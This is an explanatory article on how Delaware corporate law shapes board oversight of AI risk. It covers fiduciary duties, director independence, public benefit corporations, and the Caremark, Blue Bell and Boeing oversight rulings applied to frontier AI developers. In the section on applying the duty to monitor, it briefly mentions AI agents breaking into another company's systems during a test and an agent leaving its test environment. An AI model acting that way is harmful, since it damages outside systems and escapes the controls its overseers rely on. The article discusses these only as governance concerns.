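# Board oversight of AI risk: directors' duties, independence and incentives

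## What a board does and what its members owe

Board oversight of AI risk is the work a company's directors do to supervise the risk that its AI systems cause harm, whether the company builds those systems or only uses them. The board of directors is the small group that hires the chief executive, approves the company's largest decisions and answers for how the executives run the business. A board can dismiss the chief executive and stop a product, so it is the natural place to look for a check on a company that handles dangerous technology. Some frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have built on that idea. OpenAI has a board committee that can halt a release, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors.

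How well a board can serve as a check depends a good deal on company law, which judges and legislators made mostly with investors' money in mind. A US company can incorporate in any state, and that state's law governs relations among its shareholders, directors and executives. Delaware's law matters most because most of the leading AI developers are or were incorporated there.

### Shareholders, directors and executives

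Shareholders own a company, but the board manages its business or directs the people who do, under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*. Shareholders vote on who sits on the board at a meeting that the company must hold every year. The default rules, in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, give each share one vote and each seat to the candidate with the most votes, so an unopposed candidate can win with a single vote in favour. Companies can change both defaults. A company's charter, the founding document it files with the state, may give some shares many votes and others one or none, so a founder can own a modest part of a company and still choose its whole board.

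Shareholders with a majority of the votes can also remove a director at any time, without giving a reason. But a company may divide its directors into as many as three classes, with one class up for election each year. Shareholders then need good cause to remove a director early, unless the charter says otherwise. An investor who wants to replace most of a three-class board usually has to win two annual elections in a row.

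The executives, whom lawyers call officers, answer to the board, and the directors ordinarily hire and fire them. By default, a majority of the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of six, four directors can hold a valid meeting and three of them can dismiss the chief executive. They need not prove misconduct, though an employment contract may oblige the company to pay severance. The directors can also act without a meeting, but only if all of them consent, so a chief executive who is also a director can prevent this. A dismissed chief executive who is also a director stays on the board until he or she resigns or the shareholders choose someone else.

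Directors delegate nearly everything else. They may give most of the board's own powers to a committee, even a committee of one, but a committee cannot change the company's bylaws (its internal rulebook) or approve a merger or any other matter that legally requires a shareholder vote. A board may therefore give a committee full authority over the release of AI models, but Delaware's corporation law does not require it to have such a committee, or to consider a product launch at all. Unlike a merger, the release of a model that could help someone attack a power grid does not need the board's approval unless the directors have reserved that decision for themselves.

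### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

Directors manage a company on behalf of others, so they owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act carefully and in those people's interest. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language account, divides these into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires directors to be reasonably informed before they decide. They need only the information material to the decision, but they have to read it critically, and a court will consider how long they had, what they looked at and whether they took expert advice. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders and not for personal gain. It also forbids them to have the company break the law, even at a profit. It includes a duty to monitor, which requires directors to set up a reporting system for central risks and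 respond to its warnings.

Judges enforce these duties under the business judgment rule, which means they generally do not second-guess an informed decision made in good faith by a board without a conflicted majority, even if it ended in disaster. The State of Delaware justifies the rule by arguing that rational shareholders would want directors to take good-faith risks without fear of being sued for carelessness. This argument is reasonable for investors, who can spread their money over many companies and can lose no more than they put in. It is much weaker for people outside the company who would be harmed by an unsafe product, since they never agreed to this arrangement and have no share in the gains.

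To win on the duty of care, a shareholder has to show gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. Even gross negligence seldom leads to damages. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held directors personally liable for it in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*. Insurance for directors was already hard to get, and qualified people were turning down board seats. In 1986 the legislature responded with a provision, now in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I. Formation*, that lets a company put a clause in its charter freeing directors from damages for breaches of the duty of care. The clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of the law or improper personal benefits. Most public companies have adopted one, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL § 102(b)(7) Exculpation* (2024), part of a free online law textbook, and suits over carelessness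 have become far rarer.

Shareholders' lawyers then began to argue, as Open Casebook describes, that some boards' conduct went beyond gross negligence and amounted to bad faith, which no charter clause can excuse. The Delaware Supreme Court considered that argument in litigation over Disney and concluded that even gross negligence is not bad faith unless the directors consciously disregarded their duties. Anyone who hopes to hold directors liable for a reckless AI release therefore has to show conscious disregard, which depends on what the directors knew.

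A company may also protect its directors by paying their legal expenses and buying them insurance, including insurance against liabilities that it could not lawfully cover itself.

### One release decision before a court

Suppose an AI developer has finished a model that writes software. Its safety staff are still testing whether the model can carry out cyberattacks on its own, and the early results worry them. The chief executive wants to launch on Friday, and the board approves. Two months later, criminals use the model to shut down a chain of hospitals, customers leave, and the company loses half its value. A shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf, which is called a derivative suit. The company's charter has the usual clause shielding directors from damages for carelessness.

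Suppose a careless board approved the launch in a fifteen-minute call, after the chief executive said that testing was going fine, and no director asked for the results. The directors will say they relied in good faith on an officer's report, and the Delaware Code fully protects directors who do so. If the judge still finds them grossly negligent, they lose the protection of the business judgment rule, but the charter clause defeats the claim for damages. The clause does not bar a court order, so a shareholder who had learned of the plan in time could have asked a judge to stop the launch, but an order is of little use two months later. The chief executive is more exposed than the directors, because officers owe the same duties but the Delaware Code does not allow a charter clause to protect them against a suit on the company's behalf.

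Now suppose the launch was part of an exclusive contract with another firm, and three of the five directors own large stakes in that firm. The board is conflicted and loses the presumption in its favour. The directors can defend the deal in three ways. They can show that a committee of at least two directors without a stake approved it, knowing the material facts, in good faith and without gross negligence. They can show that the shareholders without a stake approved it in an informed vote. Or they can prove that the deal was fair. If they fail, they may have to pay, because a charter clause cannot excuse disloyalty.

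Two details of this rule matter for AI. First, "fair" means fair to the company and its shareholders, so a contract at a good price can pass regardless of its effect on the hospitals. Second, a director has a conflict only if they would receive a benefit that the other shareholders would not. A director whose stock would rise by $50 million on a successful launch has no conflict under this rule, because the other shareholders' stock would rise too. But that gain gives the director about as strong a personal reason to vote for the launch as anyone could have.

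Finally, the directors might meet twice, read the test results, hear from the head of safety and an outside expert, and launch anyway because a competitor is about to. A judge would almost certainly dismiss the case against this informed board without weighing the danger to the hospitals. The same presumption would protect the directors if they voted to wait. Delaware law therefore leaves boards free to be cautious but puts very little pressure on them to be. The main exception is illegality. If a statute required the company to complete the tests before launch, directors who knowingly skipped them would breach the duty of loyalty, however many experts they had consulted.

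### What exchanges count as independence

The standard remedy for boards too close to the chief executive is to fill them with independent directors. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires companies listed on it to have a majority of independent directors. It also requires three committees made up only of independent directors: one to nominate directors, one to set executives' pay and one to oversee the accounts.

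A director counts as independent only if the board concludes that he or she has no material relationship with the company. Some ties rule a person out automatically. A director is not independent if, in the last three years, he or she worked for the company, a close relative was one of its executives, or either of them received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve-month period, not counting fees for serving on the board. A director is also not independent if he or she works for a firm whose dealings with the company exceed $1 million or 2% of that firm's revenue in a year, whichever is greater. Because this limit rises with revenue, an employee of a cloud-computing firm with $100 billion in revenue could stay within it while sitting on the board of an AI developer that pays the firm $1.9 billion a year. The other directors would still have to find that the relationship was not material.

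None of the automatic tests covers friendship or gratitude, so a person who owes a prestigious and well-paid seat to the founder can pass every test. The NYSE does advise boards to weigh all the relevant circumstances, and a board could disqualify a close friend of the chief executive, but the friend's colleagues make that judgment. Since 2025, the Delaware Code has also given the exchange's definition weight in court. If the board of a listed company has found a director independent under the exchange's rules, a judge must presume that the director has no stake in a disputed deal to which he or she is not a party. A shareholder needs substantial and specific facts to rebut that presumption, and the fact that a person with an interest in the deal put the director on the board is not, by itself, evidence against it.

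The rules also set few requirements for what directors know. Members of the audit committee must be able to read financial statements, and at least one must have expertise in accounting or financial management. The pay committee can hire its own advisers, and the company must pay for them. The NYSE has no comparable requirement for product safety. Directors who qualify as independent under the rules may therefore get everything they know about a model from the executives who want to release it.

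This is consistent with the exchange's aim, stated in its commentary: "the concern is independence from management". For that reason, even a large shareholding does not disqualify a director. An independent director in this sense can stand up to the chief executive on the shareholders' behalf. The tests do not assess whether that director would also oppose shareholders to protect the public.

Some companies are exempt from most of these requirements. The NYSE calls a company controlled if one person, group or other company has more than half of the votes for directors. A controlled company needs an independent audit committee, but not a majority of independent directors or independent committees on nominations and pay. Nasdaq, the other large US exchange, has a similar exemption, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook*. None of these rules apply to privately held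 companies.

### Whom directors serve in three legal forms

In an ordinary corporation, directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and the shareholders enforce those duties by voting and by derivative suits. The owners of the hospitals in the example above could perhaps sue the developer for negligence or a defective product, but they could not sue its directors for breach of fiduciary duty, because the directors owed them no such duty.

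A public benefit corporation (PBC), such as Anthropic, is a for-profit company whose charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, which sets this requirement, directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. On paper, this duty is a large change, because directors who accept lower profits for the sake of safety are clearly doing their job.

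The balancing duty of directors at a public benefit corporation (PBC) is weakly enforced. Directors satisfy it if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that is not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. They owe no duty to the public as such, so people cannot sue merely because the company's mission is meant to benefit them. Only shareholders can sue, and only if they together hold at least 2% of the shares, which in a private company worth $300 billion is a stake of about $6 billion. For a listed PBC the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less, so far more investors can meet it once a company goes public. Even shareholders who qualify are unlikely to win damages. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance by directors without a conflict does not count as disloyalty or bad faith, so the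 usual charter clause protects them from having to pay.

A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The directors choose the objectives and how to measure progress toward them. They need not publish the report or have an outsider certify it unless the company's charter or bylaws require that.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors serve the purpose in its charter, which may be charitable, scientific or educational, and they may not distribute profits to owners. Most Delaware nonprofits are nonstock corporations, which have members instead of shareholders. The members elect the board by default, but the Delaware Code gives these corporations almost complete freedom to decide who the members are and whether they vote. Many nonprofits let sitting directors choose their successors, which protects the directors from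 investors and almost everyone else.

The state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, is the outsider who can hold a charity's directors to its mission. Attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf and can investigate them, negotiate conditions with them or take them to court. Members of the public generally cannot enforce a charity's mission themselves. An attorney general has many charities to supervise and wide discretion over which to pursue, so supervision can be intense for one organisation and nearly nominal for another. OpenAI is subject to this supervision because a nonprofit controls the PBC that runs its business.

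### Five questions to ask of any board

Legal form only partly determines how a board will behave when a dangerous product is ready and the executives want to sell it. Five questions cover most of the rest.

1. Who appoints the directors, and who can remove them? The answers can differ, and a director whom someone can dismiss the day after an unwelcome vote has less freedom than the appointment suggests.
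2. Whom must they serve? A charter may permit directors to put safety ahead of profit without ever obliging them to.
3. What do they know? Much depends on who writes the papers for the meeting, and on whether safety staff or outside testers can reach the directors without going through the chief executive.
4. What do they gain or lose by their decision? Shares, fees, reputation and the seat itself all belong in the count, including gains that a court would not treat as a conflict.
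5. Who can check them? It has to be someone with the legal power to act, enough information to know when to use it, and a reason to take the trouble.

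## The duty to monitor: the Blue Bell and Boeing rulings applied to AI

The duty to monitor is the main way shareholders get around the charter clauses that excuse careless directors from paying damages, because it is part of the duty of loyalty. It also covers failures to act, so shareholders sue under it after disasters that the board never voted on, such as a plane crash or a food poisoning outbreak.

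### From Caremark to Blue Bell

Lawyers often call the duty to monitor the Caremark duty, after a health care company that paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Its shareholders sued the directors for failing to catch the payments. The claim looked weak, so in 1996 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate cases, approved a settlement that brought in no money. The lasting part of the ruling was its statement that directors must try in good faith to have a system that tells them whether the company is obeying the law.

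Directors can breach the duty by failing to set up any reporting system, or by consciously ignoring the warnings of one they have, as the law professor Pierluigi Matera explains in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Either way, a shareholder who sues must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their job. A director who reads a safety report and misjudges it has not breached the duty, however bad the result.

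Most claims fail before any witness testifies. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must normally first ask the board to bring the suit. A judge will excuse this step if the complaint gives specific facts suggesting that the directors face a serious risk of personal liability and so could not decide fairly whether to sue. The shareholder needs those facts at the start of the case, and for two decades few shareholders had them.

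That changed in 2019 with *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a suit by a shareholder of the Texas ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. Listeria bacteria in its ice cream had killed three people. Tests had found listeria five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014, according to StudyBuddy Pro's summary of the case for law students. The board did not discuss the problem until two days after a recall in February 2015. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring executives to report on it. Board minutes showed that executives had passed on some good news about food safety but left out the bad.

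The directors replied that Blue Bell had followed federal food rules, that inspectors visited its plants and that executives kept the board informed about operations. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived the suit in an opinion by Leo Strine, then the chief justice (Pusey, 2019, *Stockholder Suit Against Blue Bell Revived*). Strine reasoned that routine compliance by managers did not show that the directors themselves had tried to monitor safety. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was "mission critical", and a judge could infer bad faith if the board had made no effort to learn about it.

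This ruling only allowed the case to continue. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) reports that the case went to trial in February 2026, after a committee of Blue Bell's board temporarily took over the claims and then returned them to the shareholder's estate. At closing arguments in July, the judge, Nathan Cook, asked whether "loose, unwritten expectations" that let executives choose what to report could count as a food safety reporting system. According to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Victory, Blue Bell Trial Shape Board Oversight Duties* (2026), the directors' lawyer answered that safety information did reach the board, and that even a complete failure of oversight is not enough for liability unless the directors knew they were failing in their duties. As of August, a ruling was expected later in the year. If Cook accepts the second argument, directors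 who never thought about a risk could be safer from liability than directors who thought about it and did nothing.

### Boeing's first case, and the extension to officers

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing's board had an audit committee that dealt mainly with financial risk, but no committee responsible for airplane safety. Safety was not a regular item at board meetings. Executives reported on it when they chose to, and the company had no process for passing employees' safety complaints to the directors. According to the complaint, the board treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem and did not look into whether the plane was safe to fly.

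In 2021 Morgan Zurn, a judge on the Court of Chancery, let the shareholders proceed on both theories: that the board had no real system for monitoring safety, and that it had ignored the warning of the first crash. She found evidence of bad faith in public statements by David Calhoun, then the lead director. He had described prompt and careful safety work by the board that, according to the shareholders, had not happened. If the directors knew what they should have been doing, their failure was harder to explain as ignorance.

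The case settled two months later for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. The company also agreed to changes listed in a later ruling, *In Re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026). It created a board committee for aerospace safety and a safety organisation that reports to that committee, promised to keep at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separated the jobs of chief executive and board chair. A court would have had trouble ordering most of this, since Delaware law does not, for example, require companies to have engineers on their boards.

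In 2023 the Court of Chancery extended the duty to monitor to officers, in a case against the former head of human resources at McDonald's over sexual harassment at the company. An officer's duty generally covers his or her own area and includes reporting serious warnings to the chief executive or the board. The court later dismissed the case because the board had tried to repair the company's culture, but its ruling that officers owe the duty still stands. A head of safety at an AI developer who deliberately kept alarming test results from the board could face a claim even though the directors, who never saw the results, would not.

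### Breaking the law and losing a bet

Courts apply the duty to monitor much more readily when a company has broken the law than when it has taken a risk that turned out badly. In 2009, Citigroup shareholders argued that the company's directors had ignored obvious signs of trouble in the housing market before the bank lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claim. He reasoned that companies exist partly to take business risks, and that holding directors liable for misjudging the size of a risk would mean second-guessing decisions that the business judgment rule protects.

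Directors may decide how much business risk a company should take, but they may not disobey a clear legal obligation, as Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* explains. Even the danger that an AI model poses to outsiders therefore counts as a business risk until a legislature makes it illegal.

The closest precedent for AI may be a suit over SolarWinds, a software company whose compromised update let Russian hackers into its customers' networks. The judge recognised that cybersecurity is mission critical for online service providers, according to *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics. He still dismissed the claim in 2022 because SolarWinds had not broken a law, criminals outside the company had caused the harm, and the board's poor reporting did not by itself amount to bad faith.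 He left room for liability without law-breaking only in an extreme hypothetical case. In 2026 the same court, ruling on failed investments by B. Riley Financial, again held that oversight duties concern compliance inside the company and not the detection of misconduct by third parties (Sultanian, 2026, *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims*). A developer whose model helps criminals shut down hospitals would have much the same defence if no statute governed its safety work.

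Directors who knowingly break the law have no such defence. The leading case concerns Massey Energy, a coal company where a mine explosion killed 29 people in 2010. Shareholders accused the board of knowingly putting output ahead of safety law. Strine, then a trial judge, wrote in 2011 that directors may not run a company illegally even if they believe doing so will make more money.

Strine thought the claims against Massey's directors were strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss, but he declined to block the company's sale to a competitor. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2017, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page. The shareholders had lost the right to sue on Massey's behalf when they lost their shares in the sale. A similar suit against an AI developer's directors could end the same way if a larger company bought the developer.

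The rule against profitable law-breaking is also limited when the law is unclear. The biotechnology company Illumina completed an acquisition despite a European Commission order not to, and shareholders blamed its board for a fine of about €432 million and $3.09 billion in other costs. The European Court of Justice later decided that the Commission had no jurisdiction over the deal. The Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' suit in October 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Massey Claims Arising From Close Of Merger* (2026). No valid law had applied to the company, and the directors had taken extensive legal advice and believed they could lawfully proceed. Directors can therefore risk breaching a disputed rule, provided they honestly believe the company is acting lawfully.

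### What satisfied the court in Boeing's second case

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Workers had removed its bolts for a repair, not put them back and kept no record of removing them. Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn, the judge who had let the first case proceed, dismissed the second.

The board she described was very different from the one in 2021. It discussed airplane safety at every meeting. Its new safety committee, made up of independent directors with relevant expertise, met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The directors regularly received figures on defects, debris left in planes, faulty parts from suppliers and employee complaints, along with management's plans to deal with them.

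The shareholders used those reports as evidence that the directors had known about dozens of problems. Zurn declined to treat good reporting as proof of disloyalty. She found that the reports mostly described risks that managers were already working on, and many of them had nothing to do with the missing bolts. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision*, a warning must be "sufficiently similar" to the later harm, so a general sense that quality is slipping is not enough.

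She also rejected the argument that the board had put production targets ahead of safety. The law firm Debevoise concludes in *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) that directors may set ambitious targets if they base them on an informed assessment of the risks and watch the results closely.

This ruling is reasonable as law, since directors would otherwise have a motive to ask for fewer reports. But a board can meet its duty with a good reporting system and the company can still make an unsafe product. After the first settlement, Boeing had almost everything a reformer could ask of a board, and its workers still sent out a plane without the bolts. The reforms gave the directors a good defence and may have prevented other accidents.

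### Applying the duty to a frontier developer

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). AI-related suits reported that autumn were about money. Shareholders challenged Nvidia's roughly $20 billion deal with the chipmaker Groq (Rutz, 2026, *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*), and others challenged Meta's plan to raise capital for AI. Anyone applying the duty to AI safety therefore has to reason from the Blue Bell and Boeing rulings, which concerned food and aircraft safety.

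**Is AI safety central to the business?** AI safety is almost certainly central to a company that sells little besides AI models. After a serious accident, such a company could lose its customers or its licence to operate in some countries, or go out of business. Several developers have said publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe, so their directors could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk. The answer is less obvious for a large company with many products, but the Court of Chancery has allowed a claim over one important line of business, in a suit about a drug distributor's subsidiary that illegally repackaged cancer medicines. Google's size alone would not excuse its parent company's board from monitoring Gemini.

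A company that merely uses AI has to work out where an AI failure would do the most harm. A bank has more reason to bring a model before its board if the model screens loans than if it drafts emails. The law firm Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) warns that companies are adopting AI so fast that even well-run boards may lack a basic reporting system for it. Regulation sets a fairly clear minimum standard for audit committees, but no comparable standard exists for AI.

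Boeing's reporting system after 2021 is the most detailed one that a Delaware court has approved. The right-hand column below adapts it to AI, but no court has endorsed that adaptation.

| Boeing's board had | A frontier developer's board could have |
|---|---|
| A committee of independent directors with engineering or safety expertise | A safety committee with at least some members who can question a test report |
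| Airplane safety on the agenda of every meeting | Model safety on every agenda, including when no release is near |
| Regular figures on known defects and plans to fix them | Results of tests for dangerous abilities, known holes in safeguards and deadlines for repairs |
| Notice of serious incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable | The same for a stolen model, a serious misuse or an AI agent that leaves its test environment |
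| Updates on a confidential channel for employees' concerns | The same, and a way for outside testers to reach the committee directly |

Strine (2025), in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, makes a similar case for AI. Companies tend to assign every kind of compliance to the audit committee, whose members were chosen for their knowledge of accounts. He wants a separate committee that understands how the company makes money and whom that could hurt. He also wants directors to see important AI systems at work and to keep asking questions until someone explains the systems in plain language.

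The legal minimum is much lower. Directors meet it by making a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable monitoring system and pay attention to it. If the directors who approved a launch in a fifteen-minute call, without asking for the test results, had never heard about safety at any other time, they would look like Blue Bell's board, and a claim against them would have a fair chance of surviving dismissal. If they had a safety committee that met every quarter, and they cut corners only on this launch, a judge would probably call it carelessness, and the charter clause would protect them from damages.

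A test showing that a model can break into hospital networks counts as a warning about attacks on hospitals, but an open letter about the dangers of AI does not. An actual incident is a stronger warning than a test. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026, OpenAI's directors could not plausibly call a repeat unforeseeable. A report that a company's monitoring has stopped catching problems can also be a warning.

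The difficult cases are in between. Developers constantly find and patch weaknesses in their own safeguards, and they often release a model with known weaknesses. Zurn's description of Boeing as a company whose managers were steadily working on a continuing risk would fit almost any AI safety team. A board that hears every month that the safeguards are failing and that staff are working on it is probably safe from liability, even if staff never fix the weaknesses as fast as new ones appear.

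A report that the company is breaking a binding rule puts directors at much greater legal risk. In a 2019 case about Clovis Oncology, shareholders alleged that the board knew the company was reporting results for its most important drug in a way that violated the trial's rules, and the court let the claim proceed. An AI developer's directors would be in a similar position if they learned that staff were skipping legally required tests or misreporting the results.

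New AI statutes can turn a safety decision from a business risk, like Citigroup's mortgages, into a matter of legal compliance, like safety at Massey's mine. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer's framework promises a test for cyberattack abilities before each release, directors who skip the test to beat a competitor may now be knowingly breaking the law as well as the company's own policy.

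New statutes strengthen directors' duty to monitor AI risk, but only partly. If a company writes the standard it must obey, its lawyers have a reason to make it vague. A framework that promises "appropriate testing" leaves directors far more discretion than one that specifies a test and a passing score. The statutes also contain terms that no court has interpreted, and the Illumina ruling suggests that directors who rely honestly on legal advice about such terms will usually avoid liability. The duty will therefore probably be strongest where a statute sets a specific test or deadline and a regulator has already told the company that it is not complying.

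### The Meta privacy trial

Shareholders of Meta, Facebook's owner, came closest to showing how the duty applies at a technology company. Facebook had promised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to protect users' data. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica then obtained the data of tens of millions of users without their consent, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion. The shareholders sued 11 directors and executives, including Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive. Quartz's *Meta’s leadership settles investor lawsuit over $5B FTC payout* reports that they also argued the company had overpaid to shield Zuckerberg from personal liability.

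The earlier promise to the FTC allowed the shareholders to accuse the board of tolerating violations of a legal order, not merely of choosing a risky business model. The court refused to dismiss the case in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Trial Over Cambridge Analytica Scandal Tests Chancery Court* reports that the defendants said that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the company and that Facebook had since spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme.

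The first trial of a claim of this kind opened on July 16, 2025. The parties announced a settlement as the second day began, days before Zuckerberg was due to testify, according to DLA Piper (2025). The shareholders had wanted the defendants to repay as much as $8 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports that the court approved a $190 million settlement in April 2026, with insurers contributing. This is a large sum for a shareholder suit, but it is about 2.4% of $8 billion.

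The settlement also meant that no judge decided what Meta's directors should have done. Boards at other technology companies learned that a privacy scandal could lead to years of litigation and a trial, but not what counts as a sufficient system for monitoring privacy.

### How much pressure the duty puts on directors

The argument that the duty to monitor is a strong tool rests mainly on settlements. Besides the payments at Boeing and Meta, a suit over suspicious opioid shipments by the drug distributor Cencora settled for $111 million. These sums get the attention of insurers and of the lawyers who advise boards, and a board can easily respond by putting safety on its agenda. Most of the duty's effect may come from this legal advice, which never appears in a court record. Small shareholders can also bring oversight claims, since the 2% ownership threshold for suits over a public benefit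 corporation's balancing duty should not block them.

But shareholders seldom win. By July 2025 no shareholder had ever won on a claim that a board had provided no oversight at all, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law*. Some claims do survive dismissal, and Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* describes one against directors and officers of the drug maker Teligent. Even so, directors who set up a safety committee, read its reports and keep good minutes face very little legal risk. Lawyers drew the same advice from the second Boeing ruling, but a company can follow it without making its product any safer.

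When a suit succeeds, the money goes to the company. Boeing received the $237.5 million, and the families of the people who died had to seek compensation elsewhere. The claim also requires a loss to the company. If a model helps thousands of fraudsters and the developer never pays for the damage, its shareholders have lost nothing and have no reason to sue. A lawsuit after the event is of little use against the largest dangers.

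Delaware has also made it harder to find out what directors knew. Shareholders usually build these cases from internal records, which they can ask to inspect before they sue. In 2025, after oversight claims rose and some well-known companies left the state, the legislature limited that right mainly to formal documents, such as minutes and materials given to directors in connection with the board's actions. To get emails, a shareholder generally must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential, unless the company lacks the formal records it should have. According to Sidley's *Strayed from the Path*, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld other parts of the law, the rules on conflicts of interest, in February 2026.

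The new limits will probably hurt claims that directors ignored a warning more than claims that a board had no reporting system, since minutes that never mention safety are good evidence that no such system existed. An executive may have told two directors about a failed test by email or over dinner, and the minutes may record only that the board "discussed the launch". A safety briefing that led to no board action may also fall outside the list of records that shareholders can readily obtain.

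Strine, who wrote the Blue Bell ruling, does not think boards can do this job alone. Investors push companies for quick profits, and he expects developers to use AI irresponsibly unless governments constrain them. He leans towards making companies pay for harm their AI causes even when nobody can prove carelessness, at least until there are sound ways to show that they took proper care. Such a rule would also strengthen the duty to monitor, because a company would lose money when its AI harmed the public, giving shareholders a reason to ask what the directors knew.

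## AI in the boardroom: relying on it and appointing it

Shareholders who sue directors usually have to show what the directors knew, and AI now affects what directors know. A director may read an AI-written summary instead of the full board papers, or see only the warnings that an automated system picks out. A few organisations have even appointed an AI system to the board.

### What directors use AI for

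Boards have so far used AI mostly for clerical work. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a firm that administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, sees it mostly summarising board papers and tidying up minutes, according to Birchall's *Bots in the boardroom* (2026). Some directors also use it to query the company's data or build scenario models, which estimate how a plan would turn out under different assumptions. Others use a chatbot to challenge their thinking. A director at one company that makes many acquisitions asks it to argue against every deal.

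These uses could make a board a better check on executives. The law firm Goodwin, in *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026), points out that directors who can search the record directly depend less on how managers present it. At an AI developer, a director could ask an AI tool for every failed safety test since January and compare the answer with the two slides the executives prepared. But this works only if the tool can search the test results. If managers load only the slides into it, its answer will repeat their account.

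Automated monitoring may matter more, because it operates before anyone writes the board papers. Companies use AI to look for fraud, network intrusions and rule-breaking, and to filter employees' complaints. If such a system discards a complaint about skipped safety tests, executives don't see it and so can't decide whether to tell the board.

Recent surveys cover directors' opinions of AI better than their use of it. Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, surveyed more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs. Birchall reported in November 2026 that 49% of directors said their board was reviewing which decisions should stay with humans. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* cites a poll of 500 chief executives in which 94% thought AI could give better advice than at least one of their directors. Neither figure measures how many directors use AI. In July 2026,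 Goodwin described adoption as being at an early stage, and INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* reports that most directors still see AI as peripheral to their work.

### Why the protection for reliance does not fit AI

Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on what its officers, employees and board committees present to it. Directors may also rely in good faith on an outside expert, provided the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence.

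An AI system does not fit easily anywhere on this list. It is not an officer, an employee or a committee, and according to Mondaq it cannot be an outside expert either, because it is not a person who can exercise professional judgment. Goodwin says its raw output is not naturally a company record, since it does not pass through the controls that make accounts and minutes reliable. Directors can question an engineer about a report, and the engineer's job and reputation depend on getting it right, but nobody is accountable in that way for a chatbot's answer.

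A director who claims that the tool's vendor is the expert has a weak argument, because the vendor's staff have never seen the test report and offer no opinion on it. The stronger argument is that the tool's summaries are company records. If a company runs an approved tool, and its staff check and file the summaries, a judge might well agree. The statute does not mention AI, and the law firms' cautious reading of it does not bind a judge.

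Directors who fall outside section 141(e) are not automatically liable, since a shareholder must still show gross negligence. But they can keep the section's protection by relying on a person who has used AI rather than on the AI itself. If the head of safety uses a model to analyse 4,000 test results, checks the analysis and presents it under her own name, the directors are relying on an officer and the statute covers them. They should still ask what the AI contributed and how she checked it.

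Goodwin advises directors who use AI tools themselves to understand the tools' limits, test their output and treat it as one source among several. In practice, this means checking any claim that could change their vote against the original document. *Ownership and Trust*, a paper on how courts should review board decisions made with AI, argues that judges defer to directors' business judgments because the law expects directors to own those judgments fully. A director who simply adopts a machine's recommendation gives a judge less reason to defer.

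### When a summary leaves out a warning

Suppose an AI developer's directors receive 600 pages before they vote on releasing a new model. On page 412, the safety team reports that the model broke into a simulated hospital network and that the safeguards did not stop it. An AI tool summarizes the papers in four pages and leaves out this finding. The board approves the release, criminals use the model against real hospitals, and a shareholder sues.

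If the directors made the summary themselves and never opened the full papers, they may have breached the duty of care. They would struggle to use section 141(e), because they relied on the tool rather than the safety team's report. The usual charter clause would still spare them from paying damages. To bring a claim under the duty to monitor, the shareholder would argue that the directors knew about the break-in because the report was in their papers. The directors would answer that they had read only the summary, which would make their carelessness part of their defence.

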